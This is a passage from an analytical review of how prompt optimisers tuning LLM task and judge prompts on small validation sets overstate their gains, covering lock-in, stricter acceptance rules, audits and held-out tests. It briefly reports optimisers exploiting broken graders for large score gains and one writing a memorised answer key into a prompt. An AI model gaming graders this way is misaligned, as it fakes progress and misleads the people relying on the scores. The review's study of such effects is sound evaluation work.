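2. Run the parent on a few items from the feedback pool. A language model reads the outputs and the feedback on them and rewrites the prompt.
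3. If the new prompt scores better than its parent on those few items, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the candidates.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score. It therefore uses the validation items twice, to choose parents and to choose the final candidate.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO, which generates all its candidate instructions before the search begins. It then fits a statistical model to scores on small batches to predict which combinations of instructions and worked examples are promising. At intervals it runs a full evaluation of the most promising combination, and it finally selects the one with the best full score. Hu and Tang ran the successor, MIPROv2, without worked examples, using 16 proposed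 instructions and 24 trials, each on the full validation set. This setup is close to the earlier example of 16 judges on a fixed list.

The table compares the average gain over five runs, in points, on the validation set and on the 600 held-out items. The GEPA runs that started from a one-sentence prompt had a budget of 1,000 scored answers, and those that started from an optimised prompt had 2,000 or more.

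| Optimiser and starting prompt | Task | 16 items: validation / held-out gain | 256 items: validation / held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA, one sentence | GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 1.0 / −0.4 |
| GEPA, optimised prompt | TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| GEPA, optimised prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
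| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

In the first row, the overstatement is 19.6 points, but the returned prompt's score was inflated by only 14.1. The rest is because the starting prompt scored too low by chance on those 16-item sets. In the MIPROv2 runs on TREC, the starting prompt's score on a 16-item set ranged from 30 points too low to 7 points too high.

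None of this casts doubt on GEPA's published results, because Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy on separate test sets. They also note that GEPA uses most of its budget on validation, and they suggest smaller validation sets to reduce this. Hu and Tang's results partly support that suggestion. GEPA's held-out gain was about the same with 16 validation items as with 256, probably because the smaller set left enough budget for about ten times as many rewrites. When Hu and Tang ran GEPA on TREC with a budget of 2,250 scored answers, the held-out gains were 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256, but the gain measured on the 16-item validation sets was 45.0 points. A small validation set may therefore be good enough to find a prompt, but its score is not a usable estimate of how good that prompt is.

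On TREC, MIPROv2's held-out gain doubled with 256 items instead of 16. MIPROv2 tries the same number of prompts whatever the size of the set, so the larger set requires 16 times as much scoring but does not reduce the number of prompts tried. Ties were also a problem with 16 items. In three of the ten runs, six to nine prompts shared the top score, and the software kept the first, which was the unchanged starting prompt.

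The overstatement formula predicted these results only roughly. When GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. GEPA generates new prompts from those that scored well on the validation set, so its pool already favors prompts with lucky scores before the final choice. For MIPROv2 on TREC with 16 items, the formula predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, but Hu and Tang observed 5.5.

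### Lock-in

The formula assumes fresh items, but most loops reuse the same ones. Suppose a judge prompt with a true accuracy of 0.82 was selected after scoring 0.90 by luck. A new prompt with a true accuracy of 0.86 will score about 0.86 on the same items if it does not share that luck, and the loop will usually reject it. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in, where the current version's luck raises the score that every later version must beat. The effect is weaker if the new prompt keeps much of the old wording, because it then probably shares some of the luck.

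Their data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. With 16 items, changes accepted after the first one overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 under the fresh-item model. Inflation still grew, but more slowly. After subtracting the chance error in the starting instruction's score, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 in the last ten.

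It is less clear whether lock-in blocks many worthwhile improvements. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items, only 1.7% of rewrites in generations 11 to 20 beat the current instruction on the development set, while 16% beat it on the held-out set. But most of those 16% were ahead by less than 1.8 points, which is within the error of a 600-item measurement, and only 2.3% were ahead by more.

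Drawing fresh development items in every generation would prevent lock-in, but it may do more harm than good. Hu and Tang tested this in only one setting, with three runs on TREC with 64 items. The loops accepted twice as many changes, and the final held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most proposals are harmful, each fresh set gives them another chance to score well by luck, whereas on a fixed set most of them fail to beat a current version that already has a luckily high score. Three exploratory runs cannot settle the matter, but fresh development items may not be the best use of new labels, even for a team that can get them every round.

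### Stricter acceptance rules

An obvious way to reduce the role of luck in greedy acceptance is to demand stronger evidence before changing anything, as *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues. A loop that keeps every change with a higher score on the same small set is in effect running hundreds of uncorrected significance tests. PACE replaces the comparison with a betting game that starts with a stake of 1 and uses only the items that exactly one of the two prompts gets right. On each of these items, it bets half the stake on the new prompt, so the stake grows by half if the new prompt is right and halves if it is wrong. PACE accepts the new prompt when the stake reaches 20, which requires at least eight more wins than losses. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

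ZayxShawn tested the PACE rule on small Qwen models solving GSM8K problems, with a reused development set of 40 items and a separate set of 120 to check each decision. The starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so one large improvement was always available. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no gain on the separate items. PACE made only the one real improvement. For the 1.5B model, both rules ended with the same accuracy. For the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy runs varied so much that ZayxShawn considers the difference within the noise. When the planted improvement was smaller, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE 14. PACE helped most clearly in runs where there was no real improvement to find and the model's answers varied randomly. In those runs, greedy acceptance made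 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

Hu and Tang tested three other strict rules over whole searches in pre-registered runs. McNemar's test accepts a winner only if its lead is significant at the 5% level. Select-then-confirm picks the winner on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The calibrated gate uses pilot runs to estimate how good rewrites typically are, shrinks the measured gain accordingly, and accepts the winner only if the shrunken gain is still positive.

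The calibrated gate, select-then-confirm and McNemar's test all failed to beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the calibrated gate ended 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance on average over 32 pairs of runs (p = 0.06), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower (p = 0.19). McNemar's test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points lower in the two TREC settings. Hu and Tang tried a variant of PACE's test only in their exploratory runs. On TREC with the 1.5B model, it accepted no changes with 16 items. With 64 items it gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance.

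The same rules looked better one decision at a time. When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions on fresh sets of 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the calibrated gate did 0.77 points better. This was mainly because the gate made a change in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance, and over half of its changes were still harmful. Accepting so few changes is a disadvantage in a whole run, because a few early improvements bring most of the gain. In eight runs on TREC with the 1.5B model and 16 items, McNemar's test accepted two changes in total and greedy acceptance 22. Lock-in probably also limits the harm that greedy acceptance does in a loop. In the exploratory runs, greedy acceptance with 16 items lost 5.4 points on Banking77, similar to the damage that ZayxShawn saw. In the eight pre-registered runs, the loss was only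 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

A strict acceptance rule brings the development-set score closer to the true score. In those eight TREC runs, inflation was 5.9 points under McNemar's test and 17.3 under greedy acceptance. But the final prompt was also much worse under McNemar's test, and a separate set of labels would have corrected the reported score without that loss.

### Sixteen repeated trials per candidate

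In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that more careful selection led to better final versions, which looks like the opposite result. Their candidates were "skills", written guidance for an AI agent that solves command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, so this study did not select among evaluators either. The standard loop scores each new skill on one attempt at each validation task. When Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per task, the mean test score of the final skills rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and that of the best skill from 64.8% to 72.7%. In the single-attempt runs, they saw what Hu and Tang call lock-in. An ordinary skill would sometimes reach a score such as 80% by luck, and no later skill could beat it, so the search stalled within four rounds.

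The two studies agree once we distinguish a stricter rule from a better measurement. McNemar's test and the calibrated gate apply stricter rules to the same 16 items. Zeng and colleagues kept the greedy rule but collected 16 times as much data for each decision. The nearest equivalent in Hu and Tang's study is the sixteenfold increase from 16 to 256 development items, which helped on TREC by 10.5 and 6.4 points.

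The two studies also deal with different kinds of luck. With $n$ items and $m$ attempts at each, the variance of a measured score is

$$\frac{v_{\text{items}}}{n} + \frac{v_{\text{attempts}}}{nm}$$

where $v_{\text{items}}$ comes from differences between items and $v_{\text{attempts}}$ from differences between attempts at the same item. Repeated attempts reduce only the second term. In Hu and Tang's main loops the model always gives its most likely answer, and the software stores it, so repeating an item would add nothing. On Terminal-Bench the agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Zeng and colleagues measured the effect by re-scoring every version from 32 earlier searches on the same 18 validation tasks, aiming for eight attempts at each. The original scores had shown gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points by the end of the search. After re-scoring, the gains were between −3.2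 and +0.4. The tasks had not changed, so nearly all of the apparent progress was luck in single attempts.

Whether to run an LLM judge more times or label more items depends on how stable its verdicts are. If the judge gives nearly the same verdict every time, repeated runs add little and only more labelled items will help. If its verdicts vary, averaging several per item helps without new labels, but the error from having only a few items remains.

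The evidence for repeated attempts is promising but not precise. Zeng and colleagues give no interval for the three-point rise in the mean. If each condition had 16 runs whose scores roughly follow a bell curve, the gap between the best run and the mean implies a standard error of a little over one point for that rise. The 72.7% is the score from the best of 16 searches, so a team that runs one search should expect something closer to the mean. The procedure also used 16 times as many validation attempts, and Zeng and colleagues did not compare it with using the same budget for a longer search. In Hu and Tang's GEPA runs, which did hold the budget fixed, larger validation sets brought no detectable benefit.

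Zeng and colleagues also examined gains that were too large to be luck. They studied 12 benchmarks on which prompt and skill optimisers had produced improvements, and found a shortcut in the grading on eight of them. One spreadsheet grader, for example, read every formula as an empty cell, so an instruction to write plain values instead of formulas raised scores by 26 to 40 points. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Some gains survived. GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, kept 5.5 to 7.6 points because it improved the search for documents. Exploiting such grading shortcuts is proxy gaming, which means raising a measured score without raising the quality it stands for. Held-out items scored by the same grader cannot reveal it, because the shortcut works just as well on them.

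### The 64-item audit

Even with a sound grader, a loop's reported gain needs correcting. Hu and Tang compared several ways to estimate how much a loop had improved its instruction after 19 generations. One is to take the gain on the development set at face value. Another multiplies each accepted change's lead over its generation's average by the shrinkage ratio, which the loop can estimate from its own records. The third is the audit on unused items mentioned earlier, which scores only the starting instruction and the current one. (SIREN, a statistical method for reporting the results of such searches, also relies on held-out items.)

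Each cell below gives the average bias and then the typical error (root mean square), in points.

| Estimate of the gain | 16 development items | 64 development items | 256 development items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-set gain | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| Shrunken gain | +0.7 / 10.7 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
| Audit with 64 items | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | −0.1 / 4.4 | −0.1 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

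Shrinkage needs no extra items and nearly removes the bias on average, but it can still be off by −8.5 to +5.8 points in a single setting with 16 items and greedy acceptance. It overcorrects when the first change was a large real improvement, and undercorrects when chance gains have built up from reusing the same items.

The 64-item audit has no such bias, but its typical error is about as large as the 6.2-point average real gain in the 16-item runs. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. With 256 development items, the development-set gain was typically closer to the real gain than a 64-item audit was, despite its bias. An audit is therefore most useful after a search on a small development set, which is the usual situation with judges.

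In these experiments the audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 used in the search. A team tuning a judge has to count labels instead of evaluations, and the audit's 64 labels are four times as many as the 16 that guided the search. If the team used 64 labels to choose the prompt and had none left for an audit, it might get a better judge, since going from 16 to 64 development items on TREC added 5 to 6 points of real accuracy. But the gain it reported would be about 6 points too high on average.

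## LinkedIn's judge prompts tuned on about 130 labels

The prompts in Hu and Tang's loops told a model how to do a task. SPEAR, which Lu and colleagues at LinkedIn published in May 2026, rewrites the prompts of LLM judges so that their verdicts match human labels. The team tested it on 13 judges for three products: an assistant that turns a recruiter's written brief into structured fields, an agent that retrieves information from past conversations, and a tool that suggests ways to refine a job search.

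Ten of the judges evaluate the hiring assistant. Each checks one thing, such as whether the assistant extracted the right job location or employment type. Lu and colleagues had 94 training items for these judges from one annotation round and 130 validation items from another round two weeks later. Three annotators labelled each item, and a domain expert settled the final label. Lu and colleagues had no third batch of hiring items to score the finished prompts on. The conversation agent's validation set had 50 items, and the search tool's had 378.

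### Four tools and a rollback rule

In SPEAR one language model, GPT-5.4 in the main configuration, acts as the prompt engineer. It edits the prompt of another model, GPT-4o, which is the judge. At each step the engineer model picks one of four tools:

- `evaluate` runs the current judge prompt on the training or validation items and returns a score and a record for each item.
- `python` runs code that the engineer model writes to analyse those records.
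- `set_prompt` replaces the judge prompt.
- `finish` ends the search.

One of the conversation agent's judges has to decide whether the agent called the right retrieval tools, and it sorts each case into one of five categories. With the starting prompt its kappa was 0.202. The engineer model wrote code to tabulate the judge's verdicts against the labels, and the table showed that the judge was putting rare categories into the most common one. The engineer model then rewrote the category definitions, starting with the pair that the judge confused most. After eight rewrites and nine evaluations, kappa on the 50 validation items had reached 0.976. (This was the best of five runs, which ended between 0.86 and 0.98.)

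After each evaluation on the full validation set, SPEAR compares the score with the best so far and restores the earlier prompt if the new score is lower. Developers can also set a floor for a second metric, and SPEAR then undoes any change that takes the metric below it. At the end, SPEAR returns the prompt with the best validation score. Lu and colleagues describe this as a monotone-improving optimiser, but only the best score so far is guaranteed not to fall. They also ran the search once without the rollback on each of five tasks. The final score was lower on two and slightly higher on three, so it is unclear whether the rollback leads to better prompts.

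The validation items also influence the writing of the prompts. The engineer model is not given their text, but it is given each item's label, the judge's verdict and, where the annotators recorded one, the reason for the label. Its instructions discourage memorising by forbidding phrases such as "for this dataset" and asking for general rules with a few examples. This precaution is sensible, because in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) the optimiser wrote a memorised answer key into the prompt, though that prompt was for a research agent, not an evaluator, and the key did not raise the score.

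### The best run and the average run

Repeated searches on the same judge can produce very different results. Three SPEAR runs on the employment-type judge finished with validation kappas of 0.779, 0.494 and 0.358, and three on the job-location judge finished with 0.218, 0.500 and 0.228. When Lu and colleagues removed a step that only scores the starting prompt, kappa on the job-location judge rose from 0.407 to 0.575. They attribute the increase to variation between runs, which seems right.

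One of their tables reports each method's best run, but the number of runs behind each entry varies widely. On the employment-type judge, they ran SPEAR 28 times, including exploratory runs with other settings. They ran GEPA and TextGrad only twice each. TextGrad is an optimiser that revises a prompt using a language model's written criticism. The three employment-type runs above have a standard deviation of about 0.21. If all three methods had the same mean and that spread, the best of 28 runs would average 0.43 above the mean and the best of two 0.12 above it. SPEAR would then lead by about 0.3 without being any better. The real figure would be somewhat smaller, because kappa cannot exceed 1. Lu and colleagues publish the run counts, say that the uneven counts favor SPEAR, and direct readers to their other tables.

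Their matched comparison is fairer. It gives each method seven runs and reports the average. For SPEAR on the job-location judge, the mean kappa was 0.483 with a standard error of 0.044. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of seven gives the spread of single runs, about 0.116. The expected-maximum constant for seven is 1.35, so the best of the seven would on average read

$$0.483 + 1.35 \times 0.116 \approx 0.64$$

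Lu and colleagues illustrate SPEAR on this judge with a run that scored 0.712. If run scores follow a bell curve with that mean and spread, the best of seven runs would score at least 0.712 about 16% of the time. But seven runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the illustrated run may come from a larger pool.

The difference between 0.483 and 0.712 could change a decision about the judge. Pairs of human annotators agreed on job location with a kappa of 0.74. Someone who saw only the illustrative run might conclude that the judge matches the expert's labels nearly as well as the annotators match each other, but the average run falls far short of that.

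A team can reasonably run seven searches and deploy the highest-scoring prompt, since some of the spread between runs reflects real differences in quality. That share can be roughly estimated. About 78% of the job-location labels are the same verdict, so chance agreement is about 0.66, and the standard error of kappa on 130 items is about 0.10. If the prompts' errors had a correlation of 0.6, as Mania and colleagues' image classifiers did, the part of each prompt's error not shared with the others would be about 0.06. With individual errors between 0.06 and 0.10, Hu and Tang's shrinkage ratio implies that 30 to 70% of the best run's lead is real. Before allowing for selection within each run, the best of the seven prompts would then have a true kappa of perhaps 0.53 to 0.59, compared with its measured kappa of 0.64.

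Averages over runs also show how dependable an optimiser is. *MAGE* (2026) recommends judging prompt optimisers on stability as well as peak accuracy. In its experiments with 30 training items, well-designed fixed prompts outperformed every optimiser that rewrote prompts after reflecting on errors.

### Selection inside each run

Averaging seven runs keeps the result from depending on which run is chosen. But each run's score is the highest its search found on the validation set, so all seven are biased upward and averaging does not cancel the bias. Whether a figure in the paper has this bias depends on which items Lu and colleagues used to compute it.

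| Result | Items scored | Did these items help choose the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring-assistant judges, best run or average | 130 validation items | Yes |
| Re-split of three hiring-assistant judges | Two halves of the same 130 items | Yes, both halves |
| BIG-Bench Hard | The optimisation split | Yes |
| GSM8K | 1,319 test items | No |
| Banking77 | Separate test items | No |

The bias can be bounded for the job-location judge. In one traced run, the software scored nine versions of the prompt on the validation set. If the versions were equally good and their errors independent, the best kappa would be about 0.15 too high. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would be about 0.09 too high, and real differences between the versions would reduce this further. The true average kappa may therefore be closer to 0.4 than to 0.483. This calculation leaves out anything the engineer model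 learned from the validation labels. Since the starting prompt scored only 0.035, most of the improvement must be real.

SPEAR's lead over GEPA is harder to interpret. In the main configuration, GEPA had a budget of 400 or 500 scored answers, enough for only about three passes over 130 items, while SPEAR was allowed 15 or 20 evaluations. Under the same assumptions, the best of three prompts would score about 0.08 too high, so selection could account for up to about 0.06 of SPEAR's lead. SPEAR also had a more legitimate advantage, because its search maximised kappa, the reported measure, while GEPA and TextGrad maximised accuracy. A search that maximises accuracy can select a prompt that gives the majority verdict almost every time. On the job-location judge, one TextGrad search recorded an accuracy of about 0.87, but the final prompt's kappa was −0.057.

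The confidence intervals do not account for selection either. In one run, SPEAR's judge for the conversation agent got all 50 validation items right, and Lu and colleagues give a 95% interval for kappa from 1.00 to 1.00. They computed it by resampling the 50 items, but when every verdict is correct, every resample is too. A judge with a true accuracy of 94% would get all 50 right about one time in 20, even if it were the only candidate and no selection had taken place.

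Other prompt searches kept separate test items, so they give an idea of how much of a validation gain to expect on new data. They chose among task prompts rather than evaluators, so the selection step is comparable but the size of the gains is not. In *SPLICE* (2026), a search on a sentiment-rating task raised accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9% on the items used to select the prompt, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on test items. The validation gain was therefore 5.8 points larger than the test gain, and 2.2 of those points came from the starting prompt scoring lower on validation items than on test items. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Across 17 searches that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. Of the 12 searches that improved the validation score, nine also improved the test score, and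 the other three each got one fewer test item right.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs only the scores a search already has. For each validation item, it takes the difference between the selected prompt's score and the starting prompt's. It subtracts the average difference, so that no real gain remains, and then resamples the differences with random signs to simulate a candidate that is no better than the starting prompt. It simulates as many candidates as the search tried, keeps the best, and repeats this 20,000 times to get a distribution of the gains that selection alone would produce.

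They applied it to GEPA and to SkillOpt, which edits a page of written guidance and accepts an edit only if it raises the validation score. All four searches below wrote prompts or guidance for the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The figures are in points and are comparable only within a row, because each search used its own scoring measure.

| Search | Validation gain | Typical gain from selection alone (median) | Test result |
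|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 1.9 | +4.4 |

SkillOpt and GEPA each gained six points on MATH-500, a set of math problems, but for very different reasons. SkillOpt made 20 comparisons on 50 items, where luck would produce a gain of about six points. GEPA compared only three prompts on 100 items, and its gain was above the 95th percentile of the simulated distribution.

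Even a large validation gain does not guarantee a higher test score. With a different model, SkillOpt raised its score on the HotpotQA validation items by 15.6 points, but its test score fell by 3.2 points. Giummarra and colleagues did not run the simulation for that search, and they recommend it as a diagnostic rather than a rule for accepting prompts. The simulation would suit SPEAR, whose software already stores a verdict for every validation item.

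### Scores on the optimisation split

Lu and colleagues also ran SPEAR on seven reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, where the prompts solve problems rather than grade answers. SPEAR averaged 93.8% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for GEPA, 48.4% for TextGrad and 33.1% for the starting prompts. These scores come from the same items that guided the search, which Lu and colleagues describe as the convention for this benchmark.

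The paper they cite for the convention, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), did not rely on it. The paper introduced OPRO, a method in which a language model reads earlier instructions with their scores and writes new ones. For each BIG-Bench Hard task, Yang, Wang and colleagues used 20% of the items for the search and the other 80% for testing, and they published both accuracies. Comparing the two shows how much reporting only the search accuracy would have distorted the results. For one pair of models, the average accuracy over 23 tasks was 8.0 points higher on the search items than on the test items. On a task about judging causation, it was 81.1% on the search items and 58.7% on the test items. On four of the tasks, the test accuracy was higher.

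These searches typically had 50 items and, at the default settings, could choose from up to 1,600 instructions. If that many instructions were equally good and had independent errors, the expected inflation would be about 20 points. The actual average was less than half that, probably because the instructions were alike in some ways and truly different in others.

Yang and colleagues argued against setting aside a validation set to choose the final instruction. When they tried it on two tasks, validation accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on the search items, so the search items seemed good enough for choosing an instruction. This doesn't justify reporting the chosen instruction's accuracy on those same items.

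Most of SPEAR's gain over the starting prompts is far too large for selection to explain. On three of the seven tasks, the starting prompt asked for answers in the wrong format, and accuracy was close to zero. On a logic task, for example, the prompt asked for free text when the benchmark expected an option letter, and a single rewrite raised accuracy from 0% to 95.2%. On the other four tasks, SPEAR averaged 91.2% and GEPA 87.9%, a gap small enough for selection to matter. On the causation task, SPEAR led GEPA by 76.6% to 71.3%, a difference of five items out of 94.

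On the 1,319 GSM8K test items, where the reported score is free of this bias, SPEAR's prompt and the starting prompt both got 96.5%, while GEPA got 96.0% and TextGrad 95.6%. The starting prompt left little room for improvement, so this result is not evidence against SPEAR as an optimiser. Lu and colleagues also repeated their comparison on Banking77 and scored the prompts on separate test items, which is the right design. However, sorting bank customers' messages is not the same task as grading another system's output.

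### Splitting the 130 items in half

The closest thing to a held-out test of the judges themselves is a re-split of the validation set. Lu and colleagues randomly divided the 130 hiring items into a development half and a test half of 65 each, then scored the final prompts for three judges on both halves, running GPT-4o three times on each item. Each cell below gives the mean kappa on the development half, then on the test half.

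| Judge | SPEAR | GEPA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound inference | 0.895 / 0.979 | 0.808 / 0.947 | 0.903 / 1.000 |
| Employment type | 0.820 / 0.377 | 0.480 / 0.691 | 0.497 / 0.163 |
| Job location | 0.845 / 0.594 | 0.456 / 0.173 | 0.216 / 0.009 |

On employment type, SPEAR's kappa fell from 0.820 on the development half to 0.377 on the test half, where GEPA scored 0.691. SPEAR beat GEPA on the other two judges. Lu and colleagues count both as wins for SPEAR over all its rivals, but TextGrad's 1.000 on unsound inference is slightly higher than SPEAR's 0.979.

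In an appendix, Lu and colleagues call the drop on employment type an artefact of the small development set, because a few borderline items can move kappa by 0.1 or more and the rival methods also did worse on the test half. But in their limitations section, they say that the engineer model's exposure to validation data may also have contributed, and that they cannot separate the two causes.

The appendix's reasons are weak. TextGrad did worse on the test half, but GEPA did better by 0.21. A few borderline items also aren't enough to cause a drop of 0.44. If the employment-type labels are as lopsided as the job-location labels, SPEAR's judge made about 4 errors on one half and 14 on the other. A random split of 18 errors would be at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. Still, this is the largest of nine gaps in the table, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

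A more basic problem is that the re-split cannot measure selection bias. Lu and colleagues divided the validation set after using all of it to choose the winning prompts, and did not repeat the searches on the development half alone. Because both halves had helped to choose the prompts, the gap between them, averaged over many random divisions, would be close to zero however badly the prompts had overfitted the 130 items. The re-split does show how much kappa varies between groups of 65 items. The table is consistent with this kind of variation, since all three methods did better on the test half for unsound inference and worse for job location, as one would expect if one half happened to be harder.

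For the same reason, the test-half scores are also subject to selection and may be too high. On job location, SPEAR's two kappas average about 0.72, far above the seven-run mean of 0.483, so the prompt in the re-split probably came from one of the luckier or better runs.

A valid version of the test would have searched on 65 items and scored the result once on the other 65. Even then, a single split would give only a rough estimate. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* covers several runs with separate test topics and still concludes that the gap between validation and held-out scores is not a stable estimate of anything.

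*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes judge prompts that the developers did test on separate data. These judges check AI-written clinical notes for omissions, and the developers ran three campaigns to tune them. In two campaigns, tuning produced gains of five to seven points on 20 consultations, but the gains did not appear on 47 held-out ones. In the first campaign, the developers adopted the winning prompt before they knew this, and it raised false alarms at a rate of 21.9% on new data. By the third, they adopted a new prompt only if it beat the existing one on the held-out consultations. One candidate gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations, with eight wins and three losses against the existing prompt, but it failed the held-out test, so the developers kept the existing prompt.

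## Judges checked on labels kept out of tuning

The LinkedIn team had no unused labels left to test its finished judges, and splitting the 130 used labels in half could not make up for that. Three other projects from 2026 held some labels back for testing, but their results still need careful interpretation.

### A prompt tuned on DeepSeek

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models describe data less faithfully when the data contradict what the models learned in training. The researchers gave nine models small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak topics and asked them to express each set in a sentence or two. Some sets were true, some were counterfactual (real names swapped around), and some contained invented names. This produced about 102,000 texts, too many to grade by hand, so an LLM judge scored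 each one from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the supplied facts.

The authors labelled 540 texts and revised the judge prompt to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's scores closer to their labels. Then they froze the prompt, labelled another 108 texts, and ran the prompt with DeepSeek and three other models, one of them at two reasoning settings. They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so if the human gave a 5, a judge's score of 1 counts 16 times as much as a 4.

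| Judge | Weighted kappa: tuning / held-out | Exact matches: tuning / held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 / 0.755 | 67.6% / 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 / 0.739 | 66.7% / 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 / 0.711 | 65.7% / 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 / 0.750 | 65.4% / 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 / 0.350 | 54.8% / 48.1% |

DeepSeek's kappa fell by 0.205, which Kochelka and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The other four judges serve as a control. Their kappas hardly changed on average and their exact matches rose by three to six points, so the held-out texts were not harder in general and their labels were not noisier. Because the developers had not revised the prompt in response to these judges' mistakes, the 540 tuning labels were already close to held-out labels for Kimi, and one would expect its agreement to be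 stable.

DeepSeek was also the weakest judge on the tuning labels, even though the developers had tuned the prompt for it. Overfitting may explain why its score fell, but not why it was already the lowest.

### Other explanations for the fall

Sampling error could account for part of the fall. Quadratic-weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation coefficient $r$, whose standard error is roughly $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$. That gives about 0.08 for DeepSeek on 108 texts and 0.03 on 540, so the fall is a little over two standard errors. The 6.7-point drop in exact matches is only 1.3 standard errors.

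The squared penalty also lets a few texts change kappa a lot. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, six more texts that the judge scores 1 and the human scores 5, or the reverse, would lower kappa by 0.2. Such errors are likely in Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers. It makes up a quarter of the texts but accounts for 80% of the cases in which DeepSeek and Kimi are four points apart, often because they disagree about whether a text is in the right language. None of the annotators speaks Upper Sorbian, though all know the related Czech and Slovak well.

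Choosing the best-scoring version of the prompt cannot have inflated the tuning score by 0.2. With a standard error of 0.03, the best of 16 equally good versions would score about 0.05 too high, and the best of 100 less than 0.08. If the rest of the fall is overfitting, it must come from how the developers wrote the prompt. The finished prompt has eight worked examples and many special rules that look like responses to particular errors, including a cap on the score of any text that repeats a phrase at least ten times.

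The team's sampling method probably made the fall larger. Most of the texts were good, so a random sample would have been mostly 5s. To avoid this, Kochelka and colleagues first ran DeepSeek with an early prompt, sorted the texts by its scores (1, 2 to 4, or 5), and tried to draw equally from each group. Low scores are rare and some are mistakes, so this method brings in many texts that DeepSeek wrongly marked down, without giving extra weight to the other models' mistakes. Tuning could then correct DeepSeek's extra errors on the 540 texts but not necessarily on the 108.

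The two samples may also contain different proportions of texts with a score of 1. The tuning sample needed five texts for each combination of language, type of facts, model size and score group. Many combinations had too few texts with a score of 1, so the sample included only 66 of them among its 540 texts instead of the intended 180. The held-out sample needed only one text per combination, so it may have come closer to the intended third.

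Some overfitting to DeepSeek therefore seems likely, but the drop would probably have been smaller than 0.205 on ordinary texts. Running the prompt several times on each set would have reduced the uncertainty slightly. Two other runs of DeepSeek on the 540 texts gave kappas of 0.592 and 0.568, and 11% of the individual scores differed between the two runs.

### What the choice of judge did to the finding

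The two judges gave different answers to the research question. On 32,832 matched outputs, DeepSeek scored texts based on counterfactual facts 0.177 points lower than those based on true facts. Kimi put the difference at 0.049 points, about one percent of the scale. With DeepSeek as the only judge, the paper could have reported a clear effect more than three times as large. (The acknowledgements thank anonymous reviewers for motivating the team to use a better judge.)

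A low kappa does not by itself produce a false effect. If DeepSeek's errors were equally common and equally harsh for true and counterfactual facts, they would largely cancel out in the comparison. A judge can produce a false effect when its errors differ between the two groups, and Kimi's also do. On the 648 labelled texts, Kimi's scores exceeded the human ones by 0.35 points for true facts but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The difference of 0.19 points is about four times the effect Kimi measured.

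Taken at face value, it would reverse the finding and make the counterfactual texts slightly more faithful. But the labelled texts include unusually many difficult cases. In the whole collection, 70% of texts got a 5 from both judges, so Kimi's bias is probably smaller there. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and that they cannot cleanly separate it from the judge's bias.

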